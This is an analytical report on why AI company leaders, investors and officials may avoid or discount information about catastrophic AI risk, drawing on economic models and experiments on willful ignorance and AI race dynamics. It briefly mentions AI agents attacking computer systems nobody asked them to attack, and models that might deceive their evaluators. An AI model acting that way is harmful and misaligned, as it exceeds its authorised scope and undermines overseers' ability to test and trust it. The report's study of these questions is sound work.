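# Information avoidance about catastrophic AI risk among lab leaders, investors and officials

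## What avoiding risk information means, and what else could explain inaction

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Many of the people with the most influence over that risk have publicly acknowledged it. They run frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), invest in them, or hold government posts from which they could regulate them. Most have carried on much as before. One possible reason is that they avoid learning more about the danger, or give too little weight to what they learn, because the truth would be painful or expensive. Economists and psychologists have studied such behavior for decades in patients, investors and managers. But people also continue dangerous activities for reasons unrelated to avoiding the truth, and outsiders can find it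 hard to tell which explanation applies.

### The statement of May 2023

The best-known acknowledgement is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, dated May 30, 2023, which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, a US congressman and Bill Gates. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signers. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), neither did Meta's leaders.

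The signers' companies went on to build far more capable systems. In September 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) still described the heads of these companies as fearing a race they are trying to win. There have been interruptions, but they came late. For example, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that November that Anthropic had delayed its next training run.

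An executive could sign the Center for AI Safety's statement in good faith without having decided anything about the next model. Altman had complained that an earlier open letter, which asked for a pause in training, lacked detail about where a pause was needed. The new statement dropped the pause altogether, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out. It also gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and assigns no task to anyone in particular. The Center had a good reason for keeping it short, since people found the most severe risks hard to talk about and a brief text would make it easier. Signing and building therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but this leaves unexplained why the general worry had so little effect on particular decisions.

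### Avoiding, discounting and expecting the ordinary

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, sets two conditions for saying that someone avoids information. The person must know that the information is available, and she must either have free access to it or be willing to turn it down even if access were free. People often fail to obtain useful information, but only a small fraction of those failures meet both conditions. One example from the review is a person who doesn't log on to check her bank balance because she knows the account is depleted.

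In practice, it is hard to show that someone would refuse free information. A patient may skip an expensive medical test because of the price, because she would rather not know the result, or both. Golman and colleagues add that people can use the cost as an excuse, to themselves as well as to others. Companies nearly always have similar practical reasons to skip serious safety tests of AI models, since the tests take up researchers' time and may delay a release. Clearer evidence of avoidance would be a company turning away outsiders who offered to do the testing at their own expense. Even then, one would have to rule out other worries, such as leaked trade secrets, just as a patient might refuse a free test because she is worried about her insurance premium.

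The bank customer also shows that a person can admit a danger in general while avoiding the details. She might tell a friend that she is broke but not want to see the figure, because she would then have to decide which bill to leave unpaid. Similarly, an AI executive might say that AI could kill everyone but never ask whether the model now in training can deceive its testers, or what result would be bad enough to stop the run. (A company can answer the second question with a pre-set threshold, a test result chosen in advance that is supposed to trigger a named action.) A signature on the 2023 statement is therefore poor evidence that the signer is willing to learn such details, though it is no evidence that the signer avoids them.

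People sometimes avoid information because bad news can hurt long before the bad event. Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread a person feels now about the future, and some include it in formal models of choice. Other reasons are practical. A union leader may decline to poll the members on whether they would accept management's first offer, because she can bargain harder while nobody knows the answer. Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed in order to keep an excuse, a self-image or freedom to act. A standard example is well-off people who avoid poor neighborhoods, where seeing how others live might oblige them to give. The equivalent in AI would be an executive who never commissions a test and can later say truthfully that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous.

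Avoiding information can be reasonable from the avoider's own point of view. Someone at risk of a genetic disorder may live happily for years without knowing whether they have it, but someone who skips an HIV test may infect other people. An AI company is more like the person who skips the HIV test, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in whether the company investigates the risk.

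In motivated discounting, by contrast, people receive a warning but give it too little weight because accepting it would be painful or against their interests. For example, a man whose doctor tells him to stop drinking may decide that the doctor is too strict about alcohol. Golman and colleagues class biased interpretation as a way of avoiding information, along with inattention and forgetting, but it deserves its own name here because it needs a different remedy. A compulsory test can overcome a refusal to look, but it doesn't stop someone from seeing the result and finding fault with the test. Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In a study by Kahan and colleagues that the review cites, the people with the highest scientific literacy were the most polarized about climate change.

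Normalcy bias means expecting a threatening situation to turn out like ordinary experience, and so responding late or not at all. An office worker hears the fire alarm, assumes it's a drill because many earlier alarms meant nothing, and finishes her email. She heard the alarm, so she hasn't avoided any information, and she may have no particular wish for it to be a drill. People who work on AI have had a similar experience, living through several years of new models and new warnings without a catastrophe.

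### Four other explanations

A company may understand the danger and continue because stopping alone would hand the gains to rivals. This pressure is called the race incentive. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. She thinks it would fall only to 9.5 percent if her company withdrew, because rivals would pick up its customers and researchers. She has not avoided information about the risk, and she might sign a treaty that stopped everyone while still refusing to stop alone.

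Amodei (2026) reasoned in roughly this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development but committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone. That step was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside the company. Limits on speed would need agreement among companies, and eventually among governments. This reasoning may be right, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to continue, so the executive's 9.5 percent deserves as much scrutiny as her 10.

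Honest disagreement about the risk could also explain inaction. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses ranging from 0 percent (LeCun) through about 50 percent (the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). If someone's estimate is near the bottom of that range, no psychological explanation is needed for why they carry on.

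Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. This result is consistent with avoidance, but also with other explanations. Some experts may never have come across the arguments. Others may have read a few, thought them poor and sensibly stopped. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, with the reading itself doing little to cause the worry.

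People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the chance of disaster depends on the builders' choices, which can make it very small, and that a careful company lowers the total risk by taking part. In the earlier essay, he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Someone who sincerely held these views could have signed the May 2023 statement and kept working on AI.

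A less charitable explanation is that the talk of danger is calculated. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI executives with the cigarette executives who decided in December 1953 to answer the findings on smoking by asking for more research. He argued that AI executives do the reverse, dwelling on enormous future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to handle what they have made. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, used the language of the extinction statement in a speech that also praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

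The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril offers no document or testimony about what the executives intended, and he thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. Competition would explain the failed moratorium just as well. The theory also does not easily explain why people with no AI product to sell, among them philosophers and pandemic scientists, signed. And it does not fully explain why Meta's leaders, who had a similar commercial interest in such a strategy, did not sign.

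The most ordinary explanation is that people are busy. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Nine of them described the technology as too new for their organizations to have established practices, expertise or clear lines of responsibility for its risks. The developers were better at spotting risks close to a product's intended use than wider harms to society. Golman and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their definition of information avoidance, because attention is scarce and even a free report takes effort to read. Lack of time is a fair excuse for a developer with a deadline, but not for long for the head of a frontier AI company, who employs people to study catastrophic risk and can get a summary within a day. Investors with many holdings and legislators who cover many subjects probably fall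 somewhere in between.

### Why a motive proves little

The main trouble with diagnosing other people's psychology in this dispute is that everybody has a motive. AI executives gain by playing the danger down, because investors stay calm and the executives can go on thinking well of themselves. They also gain by playing it up, because a product that might end civilization sounds powerful and rules designed around such dangers may suit large companies. Researchers who warn of catastrophe have careers and funding that depend on the warning. A critic can find a motive for any opinion about the risk, so finding one is no reason to think the opinion is mistaken.

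Critics have given reasons why Amodei might overstate the danger of AI and why he might understate it. When he called for a slower pace in September 2026, the former Trump administration official David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote in a post quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit. In December, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that Amodei "has to take this position" that careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Both motives may be real, but they do not settle what Amodei believes, let alone how dangerous AI is.

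Sacks at least proposed a test of conduct, but it isn't a very good one, because a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would fail it if it also feared its rivals.

Motives can still affect beliefs, despite this objection. In a 1995 experiment described by Golman and colleagues, Babcock and colleagues gave negotiators the papers of a legal case and paid them for correctly predicting the judge's ruling. Those who learned which side they were on before reading were far more biased than those who learned it afterwards. Both groups read the same papers, so the difference came from knowing their side as they read. Researchers can't choose which AI executives have a fortune at stake, so the evidence about executives has to come from what they do.

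### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Does the person pay for tests or refuse them? | Does private conduct match public words? | Does conduct change when rivals must stop too? | Does it change when information arrives unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information avoidance | Refuses, even when the test is free | Mostly; there is no franker private view | Little, if dread is the reason for not looking | Often, unless discounting takes over |
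| Motivated discounting | May pay, then disputes bad results | Yes; the person believes the reassurance | Somewhat, as the warning becomes cheaper to accept | Little |
| Normalcy bias | Sees little need, but has no aversion | Yes; makes no private preparations | No | Late, after repeated or unmistakable signs |
| Race incentive | Pays, if testing does not cost the lead | Yes; worries in private too | Yes, strongly | Little while rivals continue |
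| Honest disagreement | Pays for tests that seem informative | Yes | Little, if the person thinks the risk is low | Yes, in proportion to the evidence |
| Calculated talk | Favors tests that make good publicity | No; calmer in private than in public | No; seeks rules that favor the company | The words change and the conduct does not |
| Limits of time and attention | Accepts if someone else does the work | Yes | No | Yes, if it is clear and reaches the right person |

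These are tendencies, and real people will not fit them neatly. Comparing private conduct with public words helps detect calculated talk but little else. A refusal of free tests would be the best evidence for separating avoidance from honest disagreement, if one could find a case without complications. Asking whether someone would stop if rivals had to stop too is the natural test of the race incentive, but a yes could also reflect avoidance, because a person who had been discounting a warning may find it easier to believe once accepting it no longer means falling behind.

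Unsought information often comes from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not. Amodei wrote that one incident helped change his mind in 2026, when a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This change is evidence against motivated discounting, at least on this occasion. It does not show whether he had been avoiding the evidence or weighing it fairly before the incident, since he would have changed his mind either way.

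These explanations can also be true at the same time. Competition gives people more reason to discount a warning, because believing it could mean falling behind rivals. Within one company, the chief executive may know the danger and fear the competition, while a product manager has not had time to open the safety report and a large investor would rather not see it. An agreement that bound every rival might change what the chief executive does, but the product manager and the investor would still not have read the report.

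## Models of why people prefer not to know

In the standard theory of decision making, free information never hurts a person who acts alone and maximizes expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to release an AI model, and someone offers her a free and accurate report on whether it is dangerous. She has no reason to turn it down, because she loses nothing if the report leaves her decision unchanged and does better if it changes her mind.

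The argument assumes that the executive cares about what eventually happens and not about how she feels while she waits, that her beliefs follow the evidence, and that she will still want the same things when the time comes to act. It also assumes that neither she nor anyone else will think worse of her for having known, and that no rival will behave differently because of what she has learned. Economists have built models that drop each of these assumptions, and the people in them refuse or misuse free reports for different reasons.

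### Dread

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to include the feelings people have about the future before they know how it will turn out. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, applied the idea to medicine. In his model, a patient may refuse a free diagnosis because bad news would make her anxious, even though she would interpret the result correctly and use it to choose a better treatment.

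For example, suppose an executive thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her company's next model is seriously dangerous. Her anticipatory utility is −A·p², where p is the probability she assigns to the danger and A is how much she would suffer if she were certain of it. A free test would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and if it is, she can act on the result and gain B.

Without the test, her dread is 0.01A. With it, her dread has a 90 percent chance of disappearing and a 10 percent chance of rising to A, which averages 0.1A. The test therefore adds 0.09A in expected dread and brings an expected gain of 0.1B from acting on bad news. She refuses it when A is more than about 1.11 times B.

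The result depends on the square in the formula, which makes certainty a hundred times as painful as a 10 percent chance. If dread were simply −A·p, certainty would be only ten times as painful, and she would expect to suffer 0.1A whether or not she took the test. She would then take it for any positive B, however frightened she was. If dread rose steeply at first and then leveled off, as with −A·√p, she would suffer about 0.32A from the 10 percent chance alone, and she would want the test just to end the suspense. Knowing that an executive is afraid is therefore not enough to predict whether she will avoid information, because that also depends on how much worse certainty would feel than suspicion.

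In Kőszegi's model, patients don't avoid the doctor over small news, because as the news gets smaller, dread shrinks faster than the benefit of better treatment. A test that could move the executive's estimate up or down by 1 percentage point would cause a hundredth as much dread as one that could move it by 10, but would still have a tenth of the benefit. Patients also have no reason to avoid a diagnosis when every possible illness is completely curable, and anxiety can't explain why someone neglects a precaution that requires no diagnosis, such as wearing a hard hat. If all doctors cost the same, an anxious patient goes to the best one available or to none. Dread might therefore lead an executive to refuse an evaluation, but it doesn't explain why she would choose a weak one.

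There are two serious objections. Golman and colleagues point out that dread of this shape predicts far more avoidance than researchers observe, since many people will pay for news they can't use. They also report Eliaz and Spiegler's argument that in such models people dislike information equally however likely bad news seems, whereas real people avoid it more when they expect the worst. The example above has this fault, because the executive becomes more willing to look as the danger becomes more likely. If she began with a 50 percent estimate, she would refuse only when A was more than twice B.

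### Optimism, willpower and self-image

Kőszegi's patient is frightened but realistic, whereas other models let people choose what to believe. In lecture slides on wishful thinking, Leahy (2025) noted that any such model needs a reason to care about beliefs apart from their accuracy and a downside that stops people from believing whatever they like. In Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 model, the benefit is anticipatory utility and the downside is worse decisions. People settle on beliefs somewhat more optimistic than the evidence supports, and they avoid information that would force them to be less optimistic.

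Optimism of this kind can lead people to avoid information even when dread rises in proportion to the probability of the danger. Take someone whose dread is −A·p and who has talked herself down from 10 percent to 5. She suffers 0.05A less than she would with a realistic belief, and an accurate test would on average take that comfort away. She also prepares for a 5 percent danger, whereas a realistic person who refused the same test would still prepare for a 10 percent one. Optimism and curved dread can reinforce each other. Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn (2020), in *Anticipation of Deteriorating Health and Information Avoidance*, fitted a model of aging to medical data and found that anticipation combined with self-chosen beliefs gives people a strong motive to avoid testing for Huntington's disease.

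In Carrillo and Mariotti's 2000 model, people avoid information because they expect to be tempted later, not out of dread. They stay ignorant so that their future selves won't have an excuse to give in. Golman and colleagues describe one of the model's cases, a nonsmoker who overestimates the risks of smoking. She avoids accurate figures because the good news that the risks are lower than she thinks might tempt her to start.

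The same logic can make people avoid discouraging news. Suppose a founder is planning a project that will take effort she values at 3 next year and may pay 10 later. She thinks it has a 70 percent chance of success, and today she considers it worthwhile if the chance is above 30 percent. But she knows that when the time comes to do the work, she will count later rewards at half their value and quit unless the chance is above 60 percent. A free study would move her estimate to either 50 or 90 percent, with equal likelihood. If she skips the study, she will do the work, for an expected profit of 4. If she reads it, half the time she will give up a project worth 2 and half the time she will finish one worth 6, for an average of 3, so she does better to skip it. Founders of risky companies may well manage their own morale in this way, but the calculation only works if the bad news would stop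 them from doing something they should do. If the bad news is that the project could kill people, quitting is the right response, and the argument no longer justifies avoiding the study.

Grossman and van der Weele's model is about guilt. Their decision maker wants to believe she is a decent person and judges this partly by her own behavior, much as an onlooker would. If she learns that a profitable action will hurt others and takes it anyway, she has strong evidence that she is selfish. If she takes the same action without checking, the evidence is weaker, though failing to check already looks somewhat bad. She may therefore pay to remain ignorant, which Golman and colleagues list as one of the model's five predictions. The others are that uncertainty about the harm gives people less incentive to behave well, that people who behave selfishly are more likely to have skipped the information,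 that others judge them less harshly if they skipped it, and that more people will look after making their decision than before, because the information can no longer show that they chose selfishly. The dread model gives no reason to expect this last pattern.

The guilt model is the closest of these models to strategic ignorance in the everyday sense. Unlike dread, guilt also gives executives who expect to be perfectly safe themselves a reason not to know. The law can add a practical reason, since whether someone was negligent may depend on what they knew or could reasonably have known.

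### Denial that spreads

So far each person has decided alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked what happens when people who care about their prospects share a project. They all see the same good or bad news about its value. Anyone who gets bad news can accept it or deny it, which in the model includes ignoring it, explaining it away and forgetting it. (In the terms used here, this is motivated discounting.) Each person then decides whether to put in effort, and finally receives

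θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

where θ is the value of effort and 1 − α measures how far people depend on each other. While they wait, they also enjoy or suffer their expectations about this payoff.

Denial makes people feel better, but it also keeps them working when they should stop. It works imperfectly on people who know their own habits, because someone who always reinterprets bad news as good can't put much trust in good news, and so keeps the beliefs she held before any news came.

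Whether denial spreads depends on the sign of θ when the news is bad. If θ is still positive, other people's misplaced enthusiasm does some good. For example, when a bank's employees go on making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, their optimism makes the truth easier for a colleague to face, so denial limits itself. If θ is negative, everyone who carries on does damage, which makes the truth worse and the temptation to look away stronger. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion."

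This example simplifies Bénabou's model, using invented numbers. Nine AI firms have received the same bad news. A firm that accepts it can cancel an investment that would fail, a gain of 3, but its leaders then dread what the others are doing, a loss of 0.5 for each firm that carries on. If the other eight firms have accepted the news, the ninth gains 3 by accepting it too. If the other eight are all in denial, accepting the news would bring a gain of 3 and a loss of 4, so the ninth denies it too. Universal acceptance and universal denial are both stable, because no firm wants to change on its own. A firm accepts the news if fewer than six others carry on and denies it if more than six do. The example leaves out the dread that the news would cause even if everyone stopped, which the model includes.

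In the full model, both outcomes are possible, for some strengths of anticipatory feeling, when

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

Here q is the probability people assigned to good news beforehand, and θ_H and θ_L are the values of effort after good and bad news. The right side is the harm done by other people's delusions. The left side reflects the appeal of believing the good news whatever others do, and it must be smaller than the right side for the condition to hold. Suppose effort is worth 1 after good news and −2 after bad, and good news had a 90 percent chance. The left side is then 0.3 and the right side is 2(1 − α), so the condition holds if others' efforts have a weight of more than 15 percent in each person's payoff. If good news had only an 80 percent chance, the weight would have to exceed 30 percent. Groups are therefore more vulnerable when the venture looked promising at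 the outset.

A greater danger sometimes makes people face the truth, because carrying on does each of them more harm. But it also increases the damage they suffer when others carry on, which makes the truth harder to face. Bénabou found that when people's fates are closely tied, worse news can push a group of realists into denial. Few things tie people's fates together as closely as a catastrophe that could kill nearly everyone, so a more frightening warning about AI would not necessarily work better.

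Some people's mistakes also matter more than others'. A worker may lose her job if her manager ignores bad news, but the manager loses little if the worker ignores it. The worker therefore adopts her manager's attitude and has little influence on it. If this is right, hiring realists to work under a chief executive in denial would achieve little. In Bénabou's version for financial markets, investors who have bought heavily and can't easily sell have the most to lose by admitting that an asset is bad, so they keep buying and make the eventual crash deeper. He adds that regulators would normally try to restrain such a boom. But once it is so large that heavy losses are unavoidable if the bad news is true, they have their own reputations to protect and may come to believe in the boom too.

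Nobody in such a group may want to listen to a warning, because the truth would make every member feel worse. Yet when carrying on does harm, they would have been better off committing beforehand to hear it. Habitual denial hurts them even in good times, since they can never be sure that good news isn't bad news they have explained away. Bénabou offers this as a reason organizations protect whistleblowers in advance, even though everyone may want to silence them later.

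Bénabou's deniers all have the same information already. In herding models, by contrast, people copy others because the others may know something, so publishing everyone's private information should help. The deniers also differ from employees who privately see the danger and keep quiet to please the boss. Those employees would reveal their real beliefs when no one was watching, for example by selling their shares.

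In the main version of the model, anticipatory feelings are linear, like −A·p above, so nobody has a reason to refuse news before it comes. Bénabou wrote a second version for information avoidance, in which people prefer to learn their fate late. Other people's ignorance makes the future riskier and finding out more frightening, so ignorance spreads in this version too. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, showed that with other preferences, other people's ignorance can make someone more willing to find out. Some people feel bad once their prospects fall below a certain level, but not much worse if they fall further. When everyone else is ignorant, such a person already expects a bad outcome, so bad news would hardly make them feel worse and good news would be a great relief. In their experiment, avoidance rose from 24 to 33 percent when participants had reason to expect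 more of it from others. About 40 percent of participants let their choice depend on what others did, and these split evenly between following the others and doing the reverse.

According to Bénabou, the ventures most prone to collective denial include new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But his model shows only that collective denial could persist, not that any AI company is in it. The model also leaves out an important factor, which is that people can gain by getting ahead of others.

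### Racing with full knowledge

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled competitors who understand the danger and still take excessive risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

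The result depends on what the teams know about capability. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability. Cutting safety by 1 percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add 1 point of risk in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway, so the gain and loss cancel. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster, because weak teams gamble by cutting safety. If both know everything, the chance is 42 percent. The leader then has to cut safety until its rival no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut it, which requires a large cut when the race is close. A leader ahead by only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the 33 and 42 percent figures to about 19 and 23 percent.

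In the model, the harmful information is about who is ahead. The model assumes that every team knows exactly how likely its own choices are to cause a disaster, so it doesn't support the conclusion that AI companies are better off not studying the danger. A public safety evaluation could still inform teams about both the danger and who is ahead, if it revealed an AI system's capabilities along with its faults.

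Later models make the effect of information less one-sided, and in some of them even selfish, well-informed competitors need not race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) share a risk of disaster and see a rival's internal progress only after a delay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states could agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control.

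Still, knowing about the danger is not enough to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioral support for this. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. However, the experiment was a game with no real catastrophe, so it gave participants little to dread or deny.

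### Telling the models apart

The people in all these models may carry on in the same way, so an observer has to see how they respond when something changes. Some changes would be particularly informative:

- Offer the information once the decision is final. A person protecting her self-image should become more willing to look, and so should one who was worried about losing her nerve. A person who dreads the news still has the same reason to avoid it.
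- Offer a thorough test and a weak one at the same price. Dread leads people to choose the thorough test or neither. Someone who wants an excuse may like the weak one best.
- Find a fix that removes the danger completely but costs the company a lot. An executive who dreaded a catastrophe now has little left to dread. An executive who feared feeling obliged to act has as much reason as ever not to look.
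- Propose a precaution that needs no test result, such as better security. Someone who is frightened but realistic should accept it, as should a racer if it doesn't cost the lead. Someone who has chosen to be optimistic will see less need for it.
- Announce that rivals are pressing ahead, and ask people privately how dangerous the technology is. Racers may take more risks, but their estimates should stay the same or rise. In Bénabou's model, people may become more reassured just as the danger increases.

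In the nine-firm example, a binding agreement to stop would not help distinguish racing from denial, because it would remove both the pressure to race and the dread that kept the firms from facing the news.

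## Laboratory experiments on choosing ignorance

In a laboratory, researchers can offer similar groups of people the same free information, change one thing about the choice, and count how many decline the information. They can't do this with AI executives, but they can test whether guilt, dread and other people's ignorance affect behavior as the models predict.

### The hidden-information game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) designed the standard experiment on guilt for *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. A participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself, and her choice also determines what an anonymous partner gets. In the baseline version, she can see that the partner gets $1 if she takes $6 and $5 if she takes $5. In the hidden version, there is a 50% chance that the partner's payoffs are swapped, so that the $6 option is better for both of them. She can click a button to find out for free,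 or choose without looking.

*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, a later study of the game, reports that 26 percent of participants made the selfish choice in the baseline version and 63 percent in the hidden version. About 44 percent never clicked the button, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua's (2025) review of the experiments that followed. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version, so embarrassment in front of the experimenters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

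*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40 percent avoided learning the consequences of their choices. People made the generous choice 55 percent of the time when they knew the consequences and 39 percent of the time when they could avoid knowing, Vu wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Eight of the 22 articles it covered were unpublished, according to the British Psychological Society. Including unpublished work makes it less likely that the effect comes from journals preferring striking results.

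The results vary a lot. Grossman and Hua found figures for 14 published studies, in which between 16 and 73 percent of participants stayed ignorant. People avoid the information less often when being fair costs them little money, and more often under time pressure. Some studies found no effect, including work with Norwegian participants and some experiments on donations. In pilot studies, small changes to the wording of the question have made a large difference. The 40 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many AI executives avoid safety information.

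### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Vu and colleagues tested whether participants who skipped the button were just confused or distracted by comparing those who clicked it with people who received the same information without asking. Those who clicked were 7 percentage points more generous. If people had skipped the button at random, the two groups would have been equally generous.

Taken at face value, these averages also imply that nearly half of the people who didn't look would have shared the money if they had known the consequences, and that the rest would have been selfish anyway. The 60 percent who looked were generous about 62 percent of the time, so they account for roughly 37 of the 55 generous people in every 100. The other 18 must be among the 40 who didn't look.

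This still doesn't show why the potential sharers didn't look. As tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, a participant who hasn't looked has no good reason to take $5 instead of $6. Someone who was daydreaming would therefore make the same choice as someone who wanted an excuse, so researchers can't distinguish the two from the fall in generosity.

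Exley and Kessler (2023) dealt with this problem in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* by comparing the usual game with one in which a third person received the decision maker's share. Nobody needs an excuse for giving a stranger the larger payment, so people who still don't look must have some other reason, such as laziness or discomfort at favoring one person over another. The six studies had 6,421 participants, most of them online workers, and the choice was usually between 60 and 50 cents.

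Earlier researchers often estimated the role of excuses by subtracting the share of people who are selfish when informed from the share who avoid information. In the original experiment, this gives 44 minus 26, or 18 percentage points. Exley and Kessler found that concern for one's image explained less than half as much avoidance as this method suggests. They got similar results with payments ten times as large and with undergraduates in a laboratory.

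In the 2026 study, tho Pesch and colleagues followed 878 online workers through several versions of the game over ten days. The versions differed in who received the money, and therefore in which motives could explain a failure to look:

| Who received the money | Possible reasons not to look | Did not look | Shift in choices when people could avoid looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant and a charity | Excuse, dislike of trade-offs, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
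| Two charities, with a choice between a fair and an efficient split | Dislike of trade-offs, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People who looked in both charity-only versions made 41 percent of the decisions to stay ignorant when their own money was at stake. Only about half of these people were generous when informed and selfish when they could avoid knowing, so the researchers classed 21 percent of the decisions to stay ignorant as excuse-seeking. They attributed 33 percent to inattention, because these decisions came from people who never looked in any version, and 19 percent to a dislike of trade-offs.

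The 21 percent figure may be too low. It leaves out people who were selfish in both conditions, some of whom may have avoided looking so they wouldn't feel bad. Including all of them would raise the figure to about 39 percent. The participants who dropped out were also less generous than those who stayed. Even so, inattention looks about as likely as excuse-seeking. If an AI executive hasn't opened a safety report, it would be worth showing her the main finding before concluding that she doesn't want to know.

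### Dread and wishful thinking

Unlike the hidden-information game, where the harm falls on someone else, experiments on dread involve possible harm to the participants themselves. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) offered students tests for two herpes viruses and let them pay $10 to avoid the results. About 5 percent paid to avoid the test for HSV-1, and about three times as many paid to avoid the test for HSV-2, as one would expect given that people fear it more. The great majority kept their money and took both tests. Laziness is unlikely to explain the choices of those who avoided a test, since they gave up $10 to do so.

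The same researchers ran a lottery in which participants could pay to learn the result early, although they could not act on it. More of them paid when the prize was larger. People sought out news they might enjoy thinking about, which is the pleasant side of anticipatory utility. An AI founder who follows every benchmark score but seldom asks about dangerous failures could be doing something similar, although benchmark scores are also useful for business.

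Engelmann and colleagues (2024) tested motivated discounting in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In five experiments, 1,714 participants identified visual patterns, some of which meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were worse at recognizing the threatening patterns than the harmless ones. Everyone was shown the patterns, so the errors can't have come from refusing to look. The bias disappeared when the patterns signaled possible gains instead of losses, which suggests it came from fear rather than a general habit of seeing what one hopes to see.

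The bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Paying participants more for correct answers reduced it only if they could make the patterns clearer by working harder.

This is a reason to doubt that financial incentives will make AI executives realistic about catastrophic risk. Evidence about the overall probability of catastrophe is highly ambiguous, and another month of study would probably not change that. A bonus for accurate estimates might work better for narrower questions that testing can answer, such as whether a particular model tries to deceive its evaluators.

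### Does avoidance spread?

The group experiment by Sonderegger and colleagues also used a physical threat. The 465 participants, at the University of Nottingham, wore headphones and sat in groups of about 27. A lottery determined whether everyone in a group would hear four minutes of unpleasant screams at the end of the session. Each person could learn the result immediately for free or wait, and each person who chose to learn it lowered the volume of any screams by about 2 points out of 100 for the whole group. Avoidance rose from 24 to 33 percent when people expected more of it from others.

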